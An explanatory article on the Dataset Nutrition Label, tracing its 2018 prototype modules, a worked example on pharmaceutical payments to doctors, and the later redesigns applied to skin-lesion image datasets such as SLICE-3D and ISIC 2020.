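# The Dataset Nutrition Label and the Data Nutrition Project

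## What the label is for and what it takes from food packaging

The Dataset Nutrition Label is a short, standard summary of a dataset's contents, origin, suitable uses and problems. A data scientist reads it before using the dataset to train a machine-learning model. Its design follows the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packages. Five people proposed the label in May 2018, and their work grew into the Data Nutrition Project, a non-profit that has since redesigned it twice.

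### Flawed data, noticed late

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that decides mortgage applications, a developer might collect past applications and the loan officers' decisions, then adjust the model until its outputs match those decisions. If the officers turned down one group unfairly, the model will tend to do the same, and if a group hardly appears in the records, the model can learn little about it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the label, cites earlier research on gender bias in language translation and on skin-shade bias in facial recognition systems whose training data did not represent the population.

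Often nobody looks for such faults until the model is in use. The developer then has to go back to the data and loses the work on the first version, and the model may already have harmed people. Holland and colleagues argue that developers could avoid some of this harm by examining the data at the start, and that few do so in any standard way.

Their evidence for the second claim is an anonymous online survey they ran. Of those who answered, 47% reported doing some form of data analysis before building a model, 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for it, and 59% relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves from blogs, tutorials, academic papers and online data competitions. This is thin support, since Holland and colleagues concede that the survey had a small reach and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector, and their text doesn't give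 the number of respondents. They recommend a more rigorous survey. They also say the answers show a "widespread interest" in better practice, but none of the three figures measures that interest.

The five authors came together in Assembly, a programme that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab ran jointly. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021), an interest in data governance and in the harm that poor training data does drew them to each other. The Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* describes a programme for twenty-one participants with a January start, two weeks of design and team-building, a course on the ethics of AI, and twelve weeks of joint development.

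The profiles in the Berkman Klein Center and MIT Media Lab's *2018 Assembly Fellowship* show that only some of the five worked with data for a living. Ahmed Hosny applied machine learning to medical images at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and Joshua Joseph had spent most of his machine-learning career in finance. Kasia Chmielinski, then at the U.S. Digital Service, had been on the founding team of a company that uses algorithms to predict credit risk. Sarah Holland handled public policy at Google after six years advising a US senator, and Sarah Newman was an artist and researcher at Harvard's metaLAB.

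### What food labels do

According to the National Academies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribed a standard format for nutrition information from 1973 but left its use voluntary for most packaged foods. Only foods with an added nutrient or a nutrition claim had to carry it. The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* made labels mandatory on most foods other than meat and poultry. FindLaw's *The New Food Label* explains that the rules that followed in 1992 and 1993 introduced standard serving sizes, which make similar products easier to compare. The Act's supporters hoped to influence manufacturers as well as shoppers, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*.

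The panel also helps shoppers judge amounts, since few people know whether 200 milligrams of some nutrient is a lot. The FDA's *The Lows and Highs of Percent Daily Value* defines the Daily Value as a reference amount to consume, or not to exceed, each day. The panel shows how much of that amount one serving contributes, so 200 milligrams of a nutrient with a Daily Value of 1,000 milligrams appears as 20%. As a general guide, the FDA (2023) treats 5% or less as low and 20% or more as high.

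Holland and colleagues cite surveys on whether food labels change what people eat. In one, from the International Food Information Council, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the label when deciding what to buy or eat, and 4% said they never used it. In another, from the Food Marketing Institute five years after the Act, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read on the label. These surveys rely on self-reports, and someone who believes that careful shoppers read labels has a reason to say they do. People who gave up a food may also have replaced it with something no healthier. Without a comparison group, such surveys cannot separate the label's effect from a general shift towards healthier eating.

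A few months after the paper, Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2018) published better evidence in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, which pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, covering packages, menus and shelf signs. The table shows the effects they found on consumers' diets and on manufacturers' recipes.

| Outcome | Change with labelling | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
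|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: energy intake | −6.6% | −8.8 to −4.4 | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7 to −3.5 | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7 to −0.2 | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4 to +24.6 | 5 |
| Manufacturers: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3 to −0.6 | 4 |
| Manufacturers: artificial trans fat | −64.3% | −91.1 to −37.5 | 3 |

So labels have some effect, though less than the surveys may suggest. Intakes of saturated fat, fruit and whole grains did not change significantly, according to *Front and center* (2018), the announcement from the researchers' own institution, Tufts University. Many of the studies were not randomised, some of the data again came from consumers' own reports, and studies of restaurant menus often covered a single meal. Too few studies measured obesity or metabolic risk to support any conclusion about health.

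The rows on manufacturers matter most for datasets, because Holland and colleagues want the label to improve how people collect and publish data as well as how they choose it. Those rows are based on very few results. Both substances in them are additives, and Dariush Mozaffarian, the study's senior author, suggested that industry may find additives easier to change than natural ingredients. If dataset publishers behave the same way, a label would lead them to fill in a missing licence or description well before they collected data on people they had left out.

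Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, and suggested that having information at all may matter more than its form. But a later review, *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which covered literature up to May 2021, associated nutrient warnings with 3.6 times the odds of choosing a more healthful product, compared with 1.5 times for traffic-light colours. Labels that include a judgement may therefore influence choices more than labels that only list contents, which is mostly what the 2018 dataset label does.

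### From food to privacy policies and rankings

Two earlier projects had already applied the idea outside food. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft built the Privacy Nutrition Label, a standard table showing how a company collects, uses and shares personal information. It supplements the full privacy policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Read the Label* describes how the team tested several drafts in focus groups and laboratory studies. In a subsequent online study with 764 participants, people who read standardised formats found information faster and more accurately than those who read ordinary policies, and enjoyed the reading more.

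The privacy label was the closest precedent for Holland and colleagues, since its subject left room for judgement and no law required it. However, the tests covered how people read the label, not whether learning that a company sells their data led them to leave it. The format also does not always work. Apple introduced privacy labels for mobile apps in 2020, and Zhang (2024) reports that research has found them ineffective, partly because they are complex and use confusing terms.

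The other precedent, Ranking Facts, is a web tool that generates a label for a ranking, such as a league table of universities. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* that whoever produces a ranking is responsible for explaining it. The label's "Recipe" panel gives the scoring formula and its weights, and its "Ingredients" panel lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high place. Other panels cover fairness, diversity and stability (whether a small change in the data would reorder the list).

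The tool is most useful when the two lists disagree. In the demonstration on computer science departments, the formula included students' average scores on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, yet those scores did not correlate with the final order. The diversity panel showed that every department in the top ten was large. Yang and colleagues also prepared demonstrations on criminal risk scores and credit data. Holland and colleagues took this range as a sign that labels could work in other fields. The demonstrations show that one piece of software can handle three quite different tables, but they cannot show whether people make better decisions after reading the results.

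### How far the analogy holds

Holland and colleagues want data specialists to read the label while they are still choosing a dataset, just as shoppers read the food panel while comparing packages. For many questions, though, only one dataset exists, and the choice is then between using it, repairing it and dropping the project. Holland and colleagues allow for repair as well as rejection. The self-interest that makes people read food labels is also weaker here, because shoppers eat what they buy, while a developer who picks poor data for a mortgage model is seldom among the rejected applicants.

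The label also has a narrower intended readership than food labels, which are for everyone. Holland and colleagues write mainly for "data specialists", a term they stretch to cover analysts, engineers and researchers, though they note that many parts of the label need no expert training. A specialist can investigate an odd figure, which a shopper in an aisle cannot, so the label can raise questions without settling them. But Holland and colleagues also expect it to help newcomers most, and their survey found that many practitioners are self-taught. The authors acknowledge that the label may fail to prompt the right questions, so that biased data passes unnoticed.

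No law requires a dataset label. In a later book chapter that reworks the paper under the same title, Holland, Hosny and colleagues add that use is voluntary in the fields where they looked for precedents without a mandate. Somewhat reassuringly, Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between voluntary and compulsory food labelling, but they compared only the effects of labels already in place. A mandate also determines which products carry a label, and without one the publisher of a careless dataset has good reason to leave it off. Holland, Hosny and colleagues hope that specialists who get used to labels will come to expect them, and that publishers will respond. They also suggest a governing body for standards and a visible mark on labelled datasets, like the CE mark on goods sold in Europe.

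Common units are harder to carry over to datasets. The protein in a sandwich is the protein in the bread plus the protein in the cheese. Stoyanovich and Howe point out in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models* that datasets do not add up this way, because a group may be well enough represented in each of two datasets and still be underrepresented after the two are joined. Rows and missing cells can be counted in any table, but bias has no standard unit.

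In place of the Daily Value, the 2018 label offers a comparison with ground truth data, meaning an outside dataset, such as the census, that the label's makers treat as accurate. The comparison can expose a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as a zip code can for race. Shoppers have found the Daily Value confusing, so Holland and colleagues concluded that readers need to know where a reference comes from and how reliable it is. They warn that a faulty reference could make the comparison useless or even harmful, and they propose labels for the reference datasets as well. Even a perfect reference would not supply the Daily Value's rule of thumb for high and low, because whether a correlation between payments and the racial make-up of a zip code is too high depends on what the model is for.

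The label differs most from food panels in its contents. Food panels follow one layout, which Cranor (2012), who worked on the privacy label, says teaches people where to find answers and makes comparison easy. The 2018 label instead consists of self-contained modules, and its maker can leave out any except Metadata, which lists facts such as the file's size, licence, dates and share of missing cells. Holland and colleagues chose this design because datasets differ widely, documentation takes voluntary effort, and a module that displays detailed distributions could let an outsider approximate confidential data.

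Letting publishers choose their modules makes labels harder to compare, and Stoyanovich and Howe count comparability among the properties that separate a nutritional label from ordinary metadata. Two valid labels can share nothing beyond the basic facts. Holland and colleagues still promise "quick and effective comparison of multiple datasets", and expect each field to work out over time which modules its labels should contain. Until a field does, such comparison is possible only between datasets whose publishers happened to choose the same modules.

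## How the 2018 label was built, worked through on payments to doctors

The first-generation label was a prototype. In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Kasia Chmielinski calls its development a "rapid 4-month build". To keep the work manageable, Holland and colleagues considered only tabular data (rows and columns) in datasets of fewer than 10,000 rows. Those limits exclude images, audio and free text, along with most large training sets.

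People usually exchange tables as CSV files, which are plain text with commas between the values. A CSV file has no standard place for a licence, a source or an explanation of what each column means. In 2015 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published recommendations for adding this information, but few data scientists adopted them. Holland and colleagues wanted the label to provide it, along with the histograms and basic statistics that most data specialists produce for themselves when they open a new dataset.

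### From dataset to finished label

The design has two web applications, a label maker and a label viewer. The user gives the label maker a dataset and selects modules. The software fills in the fields it can and alerts the user to those a person must complete, such as the licence or the description. Simple statistics run in the user's browser for tables of up to 100,000 rows, and a server handles heavier analysis. The label maker saves the label as a JSON file, a text format that both people and programs can read. The viewer turns the file into a page that follows the typeface and format rules of the food panel.

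Because the file is machine-readable, programs can search labels as well as display them. Holland and colleagues imagined a central archive in which a program could look for, say, a facial recognition dataset with a particular licence and more than 100,000 samples. Stoyanovich and Howe also want machine-readable labels, but they add that a label should stay with its dataset and change as people process the data. A JSON file in an archive does not do this on its own, so someone who downloads a labelled dataset and deletes half the rows still has a label for the original.

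The prototype has seven modules. Holland and colleagues assigned the ratings in the table. "Data exposure" means how much of the underlying data a module reveals.

| Module | Contents | Manual effort | Subjectivity | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (required) | File name and format, address, domain, keywords, size, share of missing cells, licence, dates, description | High | Low | Low |
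| Provenance | Contacts for source and author, version history | High | Low | Low |
| Variables | A written description of each column | High | Medium | Medium |
| Statistics | Most and least frequent entries, minimum, maximum, median, mean | Low | Low | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Distributions and linear correlations for two chosen columns | Low | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Plots of synthetic data from an inferred model | Medium | High | High |
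| Ground Truth Correlations | Linear correlations with outside data such as the census | Medium | Low | High |

The modules best suited to finding proxies relate columns to each other or to outside data. These modules also reveal the most about the data, so a hospital or bank that wants to protect its records will tend to leave them out.

### The payments data

To try out every module, the team needed a dataset about people, from an organisation that could answer questions about it. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, gave them access to Dollars for Docs, its database of payments that drug and medical device companies made to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. A 2010 law requires the companies to report these payments to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal agency. ProPublica's *Updated Dollars for Docs* puts general payments to physicians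 at about $2 billion a year.

According to ProPublica's *About the Dollars for Docs Data*, the database covers promotional speaking, consulting, meals, travel and similar payments. It excludes research payments and doctors' ownership stakes in companies. It also excludes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, because companies did not have to report payments to them. ProPublica removed some duplicates, but most of the data is as the companies reported it. The prototype's description field covers how ProPublica standardised product names and rearranged the table, but it includes none of this other information, which anyone using the data to study the industry's influence on medicine would need.

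The Metadata module describes a subset of 500 rows and 18 columns, with 5.2% of cells missing. In the Statistics module, the most frequent product is Xarelto, a blood thinner, which appears in 200 of the 500 rows, and the least frequent is Aciphex, which appears in one. Holland and colleagues give this as an example of a skew readers can spot quickly.

The Metadata module gives the full range of dates, August 2013 to December 2015, but the Statistics module shows that all 495 rows with a recorded year come from 2014. Only four manufacturers appear. A random draw from the whole database is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the subset is not a reliable guide to the industry. The median payment is $14 and the mean is $134, which suggests many payments about the price of a lunch and a few very large ones.

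According to the description field, one payment can relate to as many as five products, and ProPublica gave each product its own row. The Statistics module marks 267 rows as payments for a single product, so up to 233 rows may belong to payments for more than one product. If each of those rows repeats the full amount, adding up the column counts some of the money more than once.

The Pair Plots module lets the reader choose two columns from menus and compare them. Holland and colleagues describe a specialist who wants to predict marketing spending by state and so compares the recipient's state with the payment amount. California and New York stand out. Both have many people and therefore many doctors, so they would receive more money than most states even if companies treated every doctor alike. Holland and colleagues expect the specialist to adjust for population next. Dividing by the number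 of doctors might be better, since doctors receive the payments. The dataset contains neither figure, so the specialist has to look elsewhere.

### Simulating a rarely listed drug

Counting works badly when a group has only a few rows. In those cases, the Probabilistic Model module uses BayesDB, open-source software from MIT that infers a statistical model from a table and answers questions by simulating new rows.

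*BayesDB* (Mansinghka, Tibbetts and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the method on a database of 1,000 satellites. The example question is who probably launched an unidentified satellite that weighs 500 kilograms without fuel and is in geosynchronous orbit, where one circuit takes about a day. An ordinary search for geosynchronous satellites between 400 and 600 kilograms returns two, both Indian. Widening the range to 300–700 kilograms returns fourteen rows from various countries, and small changes to the limits change the list considerably. BayesDB instead spent about four minutes building 16 models of how all the columns vary together, then simulated 1,000 satellites with that weight and orbit. The most probable answer, at roughly 25%, was an American communications satellite.

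Holland and colleagues used the same method to infer how likely payments were in each state for Eliquis, another blood thinner, which has few rows in their data. The leading states were mostly the same from drug to drug, with exceptions such as New Jersey, which was likely to receive much more for Xarelto. They treat the result as a reason to investigate further, since it cannot explain why the states differ.

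Simulated rows extend the patterns in the existing rows, which here come from four manufacturers in a single year, but they add no new observations. Eliquis was also not rare in reality. ProPublica ranks it fifth among all drugs for payments to physicians in 2015, at $18.8 million, with Xarelto first at $28.4 million. Counting rows in the full database would have been a better guide than modelling the subset. The module makes more sense when a group is rare in all existing data, but even then readers have to trust a model that they can see only as a chart on the label.

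The MIT group that built BayesDB has since built a faster system. Huot, Ghavami and colleagues (2024) report in *GenSQL* that it ran ten test queries 1.7 to 6.8 times as fast as BayesDB. It can also calculate exactly some probabilities that BayesDB estimates by sampling. Neither improvement would help with an unrepresentative subset.

### Comparing payments with the census

The Ground Truth Correlations module looks for links between the dataset and the make-up of the population. Holland and colleagues used the 2010 census as ground truth data, matched it to the payments by zip code, and calculated the Pearson correlation between each demographic share and the payments. For two quantities x and y, measured in each zip code i, the formula is:

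$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages across zip codes. The numerator is positive when zip codes that are above average on x tend to be above average on y too. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and +1, and at either extreme the points fall exactly on a straight line. A value near 0 means that x and y have little or no linear relationship, though they may still have a curved one.

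Holland and colleagues report a slight positive correlation between white zip codes and payments and a slight negative one between rural zip codes and payments, with similar trends for spending per person. Their account is not entirely clear, because they also use total payments as their example of negative correlations with demographics and spending per person as their example of positive ones. The comparison is also hard to retrace from the label because none of the 18 columns it describes is a zip code. The team must have taken the zip codes from another table.

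An invented example shows how much depends on the choice between totals and amounts per person.

| Zip code (invented) | White share | Population | Total payments | Payments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 |
| B | 70% | 2,000 | $8,000 | $4 |
| C | 50% | 4,000 | $12,000 | $3 |
| D | 30% | 6,000 | $12,000 | $2 |
| E | 10% | 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |

The average white share is 50% and the average total is $9,400. Zip code A's white share is 40 points above average and its total is $4,400 below average, so it contributes 40 × −4,400 = −176,000 to the numerator of the formula. All five contributions add up to −280,000. The denominator is the square root of 4,000 × 35,200,000, or about 375,000, so the correlation is about −0.75. For payments per person the correlation is exactly +1, because payments fall by one dollar per person with each 20-point fall in the white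 share.

Both calculations are correct. In the example, the less white zip codes receive more money in total (except that E receives less than C and D) but less per person, because they have more residents. A reader who sees only the totals may conclude that companies favour less white areas, and one who sees only the amounts per person may conclude the opposite. Totals are useful for forecasting where money will go, while amounts per person are better for comparing areas of different sizes. Holland and colleagues rate this module low on subjectivity, which is fair for the arithmetic, but the label's maker still has to choose the variable.

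Neither figure describes individuals. The census counts residents, but the payments go to doctors, who may live elsewhere and treat patients from several zip codes. Even a correlation of +1 would not show that white doctors received more, or that doctors with white patients did. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of reading group-level correlations as facts about individuals. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts the classic case from the sociologist W. S. Robinson, who found that American states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains that many different combinations of individuals can produce the same group totals.

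The module can still help someone building a model. A model that takes zip codes as input can learn patterns across areas, so an area-level correlation is a reasonable warning that race may affect its predictions through zip codes.

### Limitations and the authors' answers

Holland and colleagues doubt that one design can serve datasets of every type, size and field, and their answer is to make the label modular. Some labels will also need an expert to make them, because software may not, for example, recognise a zip code in a column called "geographic area". The researchers suggest that the Provenance module could name the label's maker and that person's relationship to the dataset. Choosing among modules works better for new kinds of tables than for data that isn't in tables. A collection of photographs has no columns to describe, count or plot unless someone first creates a table about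 the photographs, and much of the prototype would therefore need replacing.

"The Dataset Nutrition Label" proposes labels for ground truth datasets, which could include a comments module where users can report flaws. But such a label might need another reference dataset to compare against. A sound reference can also be out of date. For example, the prototype compares payments from 2013 to 2015 with a census from 2010.

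Proxies are harder to detect. Zip codes are the best known, but complex models may find others that no person would think of. Holland and colleagues hope to add new detection tools as modules as they become available. BayesDB could already do some of this. Mansinghka and colleagues used it on the satellite data to estimate the probability that each pair of columns was related, and it detected a link between altitude and orbital period that ordinary correlation missed. The prototype used BayesDB to simulate payments rather than to look for proxies.

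The paper's most ambitious idea is that a label might stand in for private data, so that an auditor could examine what went into a model without seeing the records. Holland and colleagues call this a distant possibility that needs further investigation. Even simple statistics can reveal single records. The prototype's maximum of $5,000, for example, is an actual payment, which is harmless to show from a public database but might not be from a hospital's billing records. Leaving such figures out protects people but gives the auditor less to examine. The data's owner would probably also have to make the label, so the auditor would depend on the party being audited. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) still lists proprietary data as a challenge, because the project's team needs access to a dataset to label it.

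Holland and colleagues also leave open how much information a label should show, and recommend testing different designs. They describe the prototype as a proof of concept, and it showed that a small team could build seven quite different modules on one dataset and present them together. They did not test whether people with a label chose better data than people without one, so their statements that the label speeds up decisions and leads to better models are predictions. They hoped to publish labels for open datasets and study the effects, but in their later book chapter they repeat the 2018 results and still describe that study as a plan.

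After the launch, the project collected feedback from data scientists, dataset owners and others. Chmielinski and colleagues report that practitioners often wanted to know about problems that affected their particular use of a dataset, and that a single static label could not provide this for everyone. The next version therefore moved from statistics towards written, qualitative information.

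## How to make and read a label since the 2020 redesign

Feedback on the 2018 prototype showed that readers wanted warnings specific to their own use. Chmielinski and colleagues also heard that many data scientists want to deal with flaws in their data but lack the time, expertise or a suitable tool to find them. They do not report how many people they asked.

The second-generation label is an interactive web page where the reader chooses a use for the dataset and then sees the problems relevant to it. The project published it in late 2020 with a set of pilot labels, although the paper about it is dated 2022. One pilot covered the COVID Tracking Project's figures for US states, and another covered data on evictions and housing complaints in New York City from JustFix.nyc. The project also worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center on ISIC 2018 and ISIC 2020, two sets of skin-lesion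 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a partnership of universities and companies. Written questions, such as who took the pictures, of whom and why, work for images as well as tables, unlike most of the 2018 modules.

### Reading a second-generation label

The label opens on the Overview pane. The case study *Dataset Nutrition Label* lists its four parts: a short description of the dataset, a count of alerts, a list of use cases and a set of badges. The project's guide lists nine badges.

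| Badge | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Quality review | Yes, no |
| Ethical review | Yes, no |
| Individual-level data | Yes, no |
| Information about people | Yes, no |
| Information about subpopulations | Yes, no |
| Licence | Commercial, non-commercial |
| Funding source | One non-profit, one for-profit, government, several |
| Update frequency | Daily, weekly, annually, static |
| Data source | One, several |

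Most badges record facts that are neither good nor bad in themselves. "Ethical review: yes" means a review took place, but the reader has to look further to learn who did it and what they concluded.

In the next pane, Use Cases & Alerts, the reader picks a use case and then a "prediction", the statistical task that would answer it (called a modelling objective in the guide). For ISIC 2018, one such task is to diagnose a lesion from an image. The label then shows the alerts that apply to that choice.

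Consumer Reports gives an example from taxbills.nyc, a dataset on New York housing. One suggested use is to predict the number of rent-stabilised flats in the city, which have legal limits on rent increases. The label includes a warning that some of the counts are estimates, with instructions for finding and, if necessary, removing them. Kasia Chmielinski compares this to an allergen warning on food, which is harder to miss than an item in a list of ingredients. If the estimates are more common for some kinds of building, though, removing them will leave those buildings under-represented.

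The colour of an alert depends on whether the issue has a known remedy. Red marks an issue with no known remedy, such as missing data, which is the guide's example. Yellow marks an issue with a known remedy, such as a licence restriction, which users can handle by following the licence. Green marks an "FYI", useful information that needs no action. The case study also mentions issues that a user might be able to mitigate.

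A reader can easily mistake these colours for a measure of how serious an issue is. Missing entries in a column that the model never uses would get a red alert but do no harm, while a licence restriction marked yellow could rule out a commercial product. The guide's example is also too strict, because statisticians can often estimate missing values from the rest of the data if they understand why the values are missing.

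The software generates most FYIs from answers elsewhere on the label. The label's maker has to write the other alerts and tie them to particular predictions. If an alert concerns certain communities, the label lists those communities under the heading "Potentials for Harm".

The last pane, Dataset Info, holds longer answers about the dataset's description, composition, provenance, collection and management. Many of its questions come from datasheets. Readers whose use case is missing from the list must rely on this pane, and the guide also advises them to consult a subject expert.

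### What changed in the third generation

The label's third generation was probably designed in 2022, with public release planned for early 2023. The Data Nutrition Project dates it to 2022, while Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* gives early 2023 for the planned launch of the label and a test version of the Label Maker, but already describes the label as "now in its third generation."

The third-generation label has a bar at the top about the label itself, metadata on the left, a use case matrix at the top right and inference risks below the matrix. It keeps the badges. It also names high-risk uses alongside intended ones. The second generation listed only use cases for which a dataset might be suitable, so readers had to work out the unsuitable ones from the alerts and the Dataset Info pane.

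Inference risks replace alerts. Each is a rated risk that conclusions drawn from the dataset will mislead or harm, and readers can expand it to see the reasons for the rating. Green now means "safe", yellow "risky" and grey "unknown". Readers used to the older labels could misread yellow as meaning that a remedy exists.

Before the Label Maker, anyone who wanted a label had to follow the published method by hand or ask the project to collaborate. The Label Maker is a web questionnaire on ownership, licensing, collection, annotation, ethical review, intended uses and risks. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of questions at about 60, while Data x Direction's *Data Tools* counts 51. Some questions appear only after particular answers, which may explain part of the difference.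 The 2018 software calculated some of the label from the data, but the Label Maker depends on what the person filling it in knows and chooses to write.

### Making the SLICE-3D label

Li and colleagues used the Label Maker on SLICE-3D, a set of 401,059 small pictures of skin lesions from 1,042 patients. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven dermatology centres in Europe, Australia and the United States produced it. A booth with 92 cameras photographs all of a patient's exposed skin at once, and software cuts out a 15-millimetre square around each lesion. The pictures are meant for models that use ordinary photographs, such as those patients send from their phones, to help decide who should see a dermatologist. A 2024 competition based on the dataset drew more than 13,000 entrants, so any flaw in it could affect many models.

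Li and colleagues based their answers on the dataset paper, information on Kaggle, a platform for data competitions, and correspondence with the dataset's curators. Two dermatologists who research medical AI then checked the draft in online working sessions. The team revised the label until it had addressed all their comments, and the project approved it for publication.

The table sets the problems that the label flags beside the details in the dataset paper.

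| Flagged problem | Details | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No record of skin tone | The centres drew on existing images and could not document it afterwards | Developers cannot compare a model's accuracy across skin tones |
| Class imbalance | 393 malignant lesions, about 0.1% of the total | A model that never detects cancer is right 99.9% of the time |
| Missing rare diagnoses | Three types of cancer, with no Merkel cell carcinoma | A model cannot learn to recognise the missing types |
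| Low resolution | About 133 by 133 pixels | Fine structures disappear |
| Hidden proxies or under-represented groups | Patients from specialist centres for people at high risk | A model may fail on other patients |

By the dataset paper's counts, New York supplied 99% of the images taken in white light, and its share of malignant lesions is about two-thirds higher than that of the other centres combined. A model could therefore learn to use the lighting as a proxy for cancer.

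Grey ratings deserve as much attention as yellow ones. For example, nobody knows how many people with dark skin are in SLICE-3D, and the lack of a figure does not reduce the risk. The scale has no level above "risky", so readers have to open each item to tell a minor problem from a reason to reject the dataset.

The label lists training triage models on non-dermoscopic images (those taken without a dermatologist's lighted magnifier) as a suitable use. It cautions against diagnosing rare lesion types and against using the resulting models on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading skin-lesion models performed significantly worse on darker skin.

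In the dataset's own paper, Kurtansky and colleagues liken the crops' resolution to that of smartphone photographs. Li and colleagues are blunter in the label, calling the crops low-resolution even compared with pictures from modern phones.

However, Li and colleagues do not mention in their article that almost all the benign labels are assumptions, made because a dermatologist examined the patient and saw no need for a biopsy. Kurtansky and colleagues call these labels "weak". Pathology reports confirm all the malignant lesions, but if one in a thousand of the benign labels were wrong, the benign class would contain about 400 cancers, more than the dataset identifies. A developer who read only a summary of the main risks could miss this weakness.

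### Choosing between two skin datasets

ISIC 2020 also has a third-generation label, so a developer can compare the two datasets section by section. The fixed questions make this easier than it was in 2018, when two labels could contain different modules. The figures below come from the SLICE-3D paper and *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021).

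| | ISIC 2020 | SLICE-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 33,126 | 401,059 |
| Patients | 2,056 | 1,042 |
| Type of image | Taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier | Crops from whole-body photographs |
| Average size | 12.7 million pixels | About 18,000 pixels |
| Melanomas | 584 | 157 |
| Other skin cancers | None | 236 |
| Benign lesions | Chosen because they could pass for melanoma | Most lesions above 2.5 mm, and some smaller ones |
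| Licence | Non-commercial | Non-commercial, with a commercial subset |

SLICE-3D has twelve times as many images as ISIC 2020 but only about a quarter as many melanomas. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset by the type of image that the finished model will receive. ISIC 2020 suits a tool for dermatologists who use a dermatoscope, and SLICE-3D suits one that sorts photographs sent in by patients. A phone app trained on ISIC 2020 would have learned from details that a phone may not capture. Its training images would also include few of the ordinary moles that doctors seldom photograph. Kurtansky and colleagues say the consequences of such a gap are uncertain.

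The licence alone may decide the choice, because a company that wants to sell its model cannot use either full dataset. Kurtansky and colleagues offer a separate version with data from the four centres that allow commercial use. By their counts, it has 217,477 images and 294 malignant lesions, or 54% of the images and 75% of the malignant lesions in the full set.

Neither dataset is enough for a model that has to work on darker skin. Rotemberg and colleagues warn that large collections like theirs tend to under-represent darker skin, and SLICE-3D does not record skin tone. The developer would need to find or collect other images.

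Data x Direction cautions that labels may not work well for images and other unstructured data. The two skin labels suggest that labels can work well for images, at least when the important problems concern who was photographed and how. A written questionnaire is less likely to reveal faults within the pictures. For example, ISIC 2020 contains 425 exact duplicates. Its creators report them, but a person answering questions from memory could easily miss them.

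### Changing data, new uses and private records

A label describes a dataset at one moment. Chmielinski and colleagues date each label and argue that much of its content remains valid as long as the data's use cases and structure stay the same. This is true of a licence or a funding source, but it is less convincing for figures such as COVID case counts, because a state can change whom it tests without changing the dataset's columns. Chmielinski and colleagues accept that some harms will emerge only later and that only future versions may address them.

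A label also can't cover every use. A reader whose use isn't listed may find few relevant warnings and take that as approval. Listing high-risk uses helps only where the label's maker foresaw the danger. For everything else, the guide advises consulting an expert, which is sound but hard to follow for the practitioners who said they lacked time and expertise.

For private datasets, Chmielinski and colleagues considered automating the work so that the project would not need access to the data. With the Label Maker, a dataset's owner can answer the questions without sharing any records. Outsiders can read the answers but cannot check them without access to the data.

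Li and colleagues acknowledge that the process is partly subjective and that labels may vary as a result. For example, two people answering honestly and carefully could disagree about whether an unexplored proxy makes a dataset "risky" or "unknown". Standard questions and expert reviewers should reduce the variation. Measuring the reduction would require separate teams to label the same dataset, and Li and colleagues report no such test. They also note that expert review may be too costly for some datasets and that the necessary metadata is not always available.

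### Who writes and approves a label

In the pilots, the project chose the use cases and wrote the alerts with dataset owners and subject experts. Owners usually know their data best, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering label. Chmielinski and colleagues recognised that someone might use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset, making known problems look acceptable. They wrote that this was impossible with the 2020 version but might become possible later. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the project helped make every label. Owners can now fill in a questionnaire themselves, so the main safeguard is the project's approval.

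SLICE-3D received that approval, but the people involved already worked together. Li and colleagues' paper has seven authors, of whom Matthew Taylor and Kasia Chmielinski belong to the project, and Allan Halpern and Veronica Rotemberg also co-wrote the dataset paper. The label still describes the dataset's faults openly, but it is a weak test of the approval process because nobody was trying to hide them.

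The project also sells certified labels for proprietary datasets through its "Label-as-a-Service", partly to help owners build public trust. The client pays the organisation that judges its data, a conflict of interest also found in financial auditing. Clear certification rules would make the conflict easier to manage, but the project's home page, which lists work from as late as 2024, describes the validation process as unfinished. Anyone relying on a certified label should therefore find out who answered the questions and whether the project examined the data itself.

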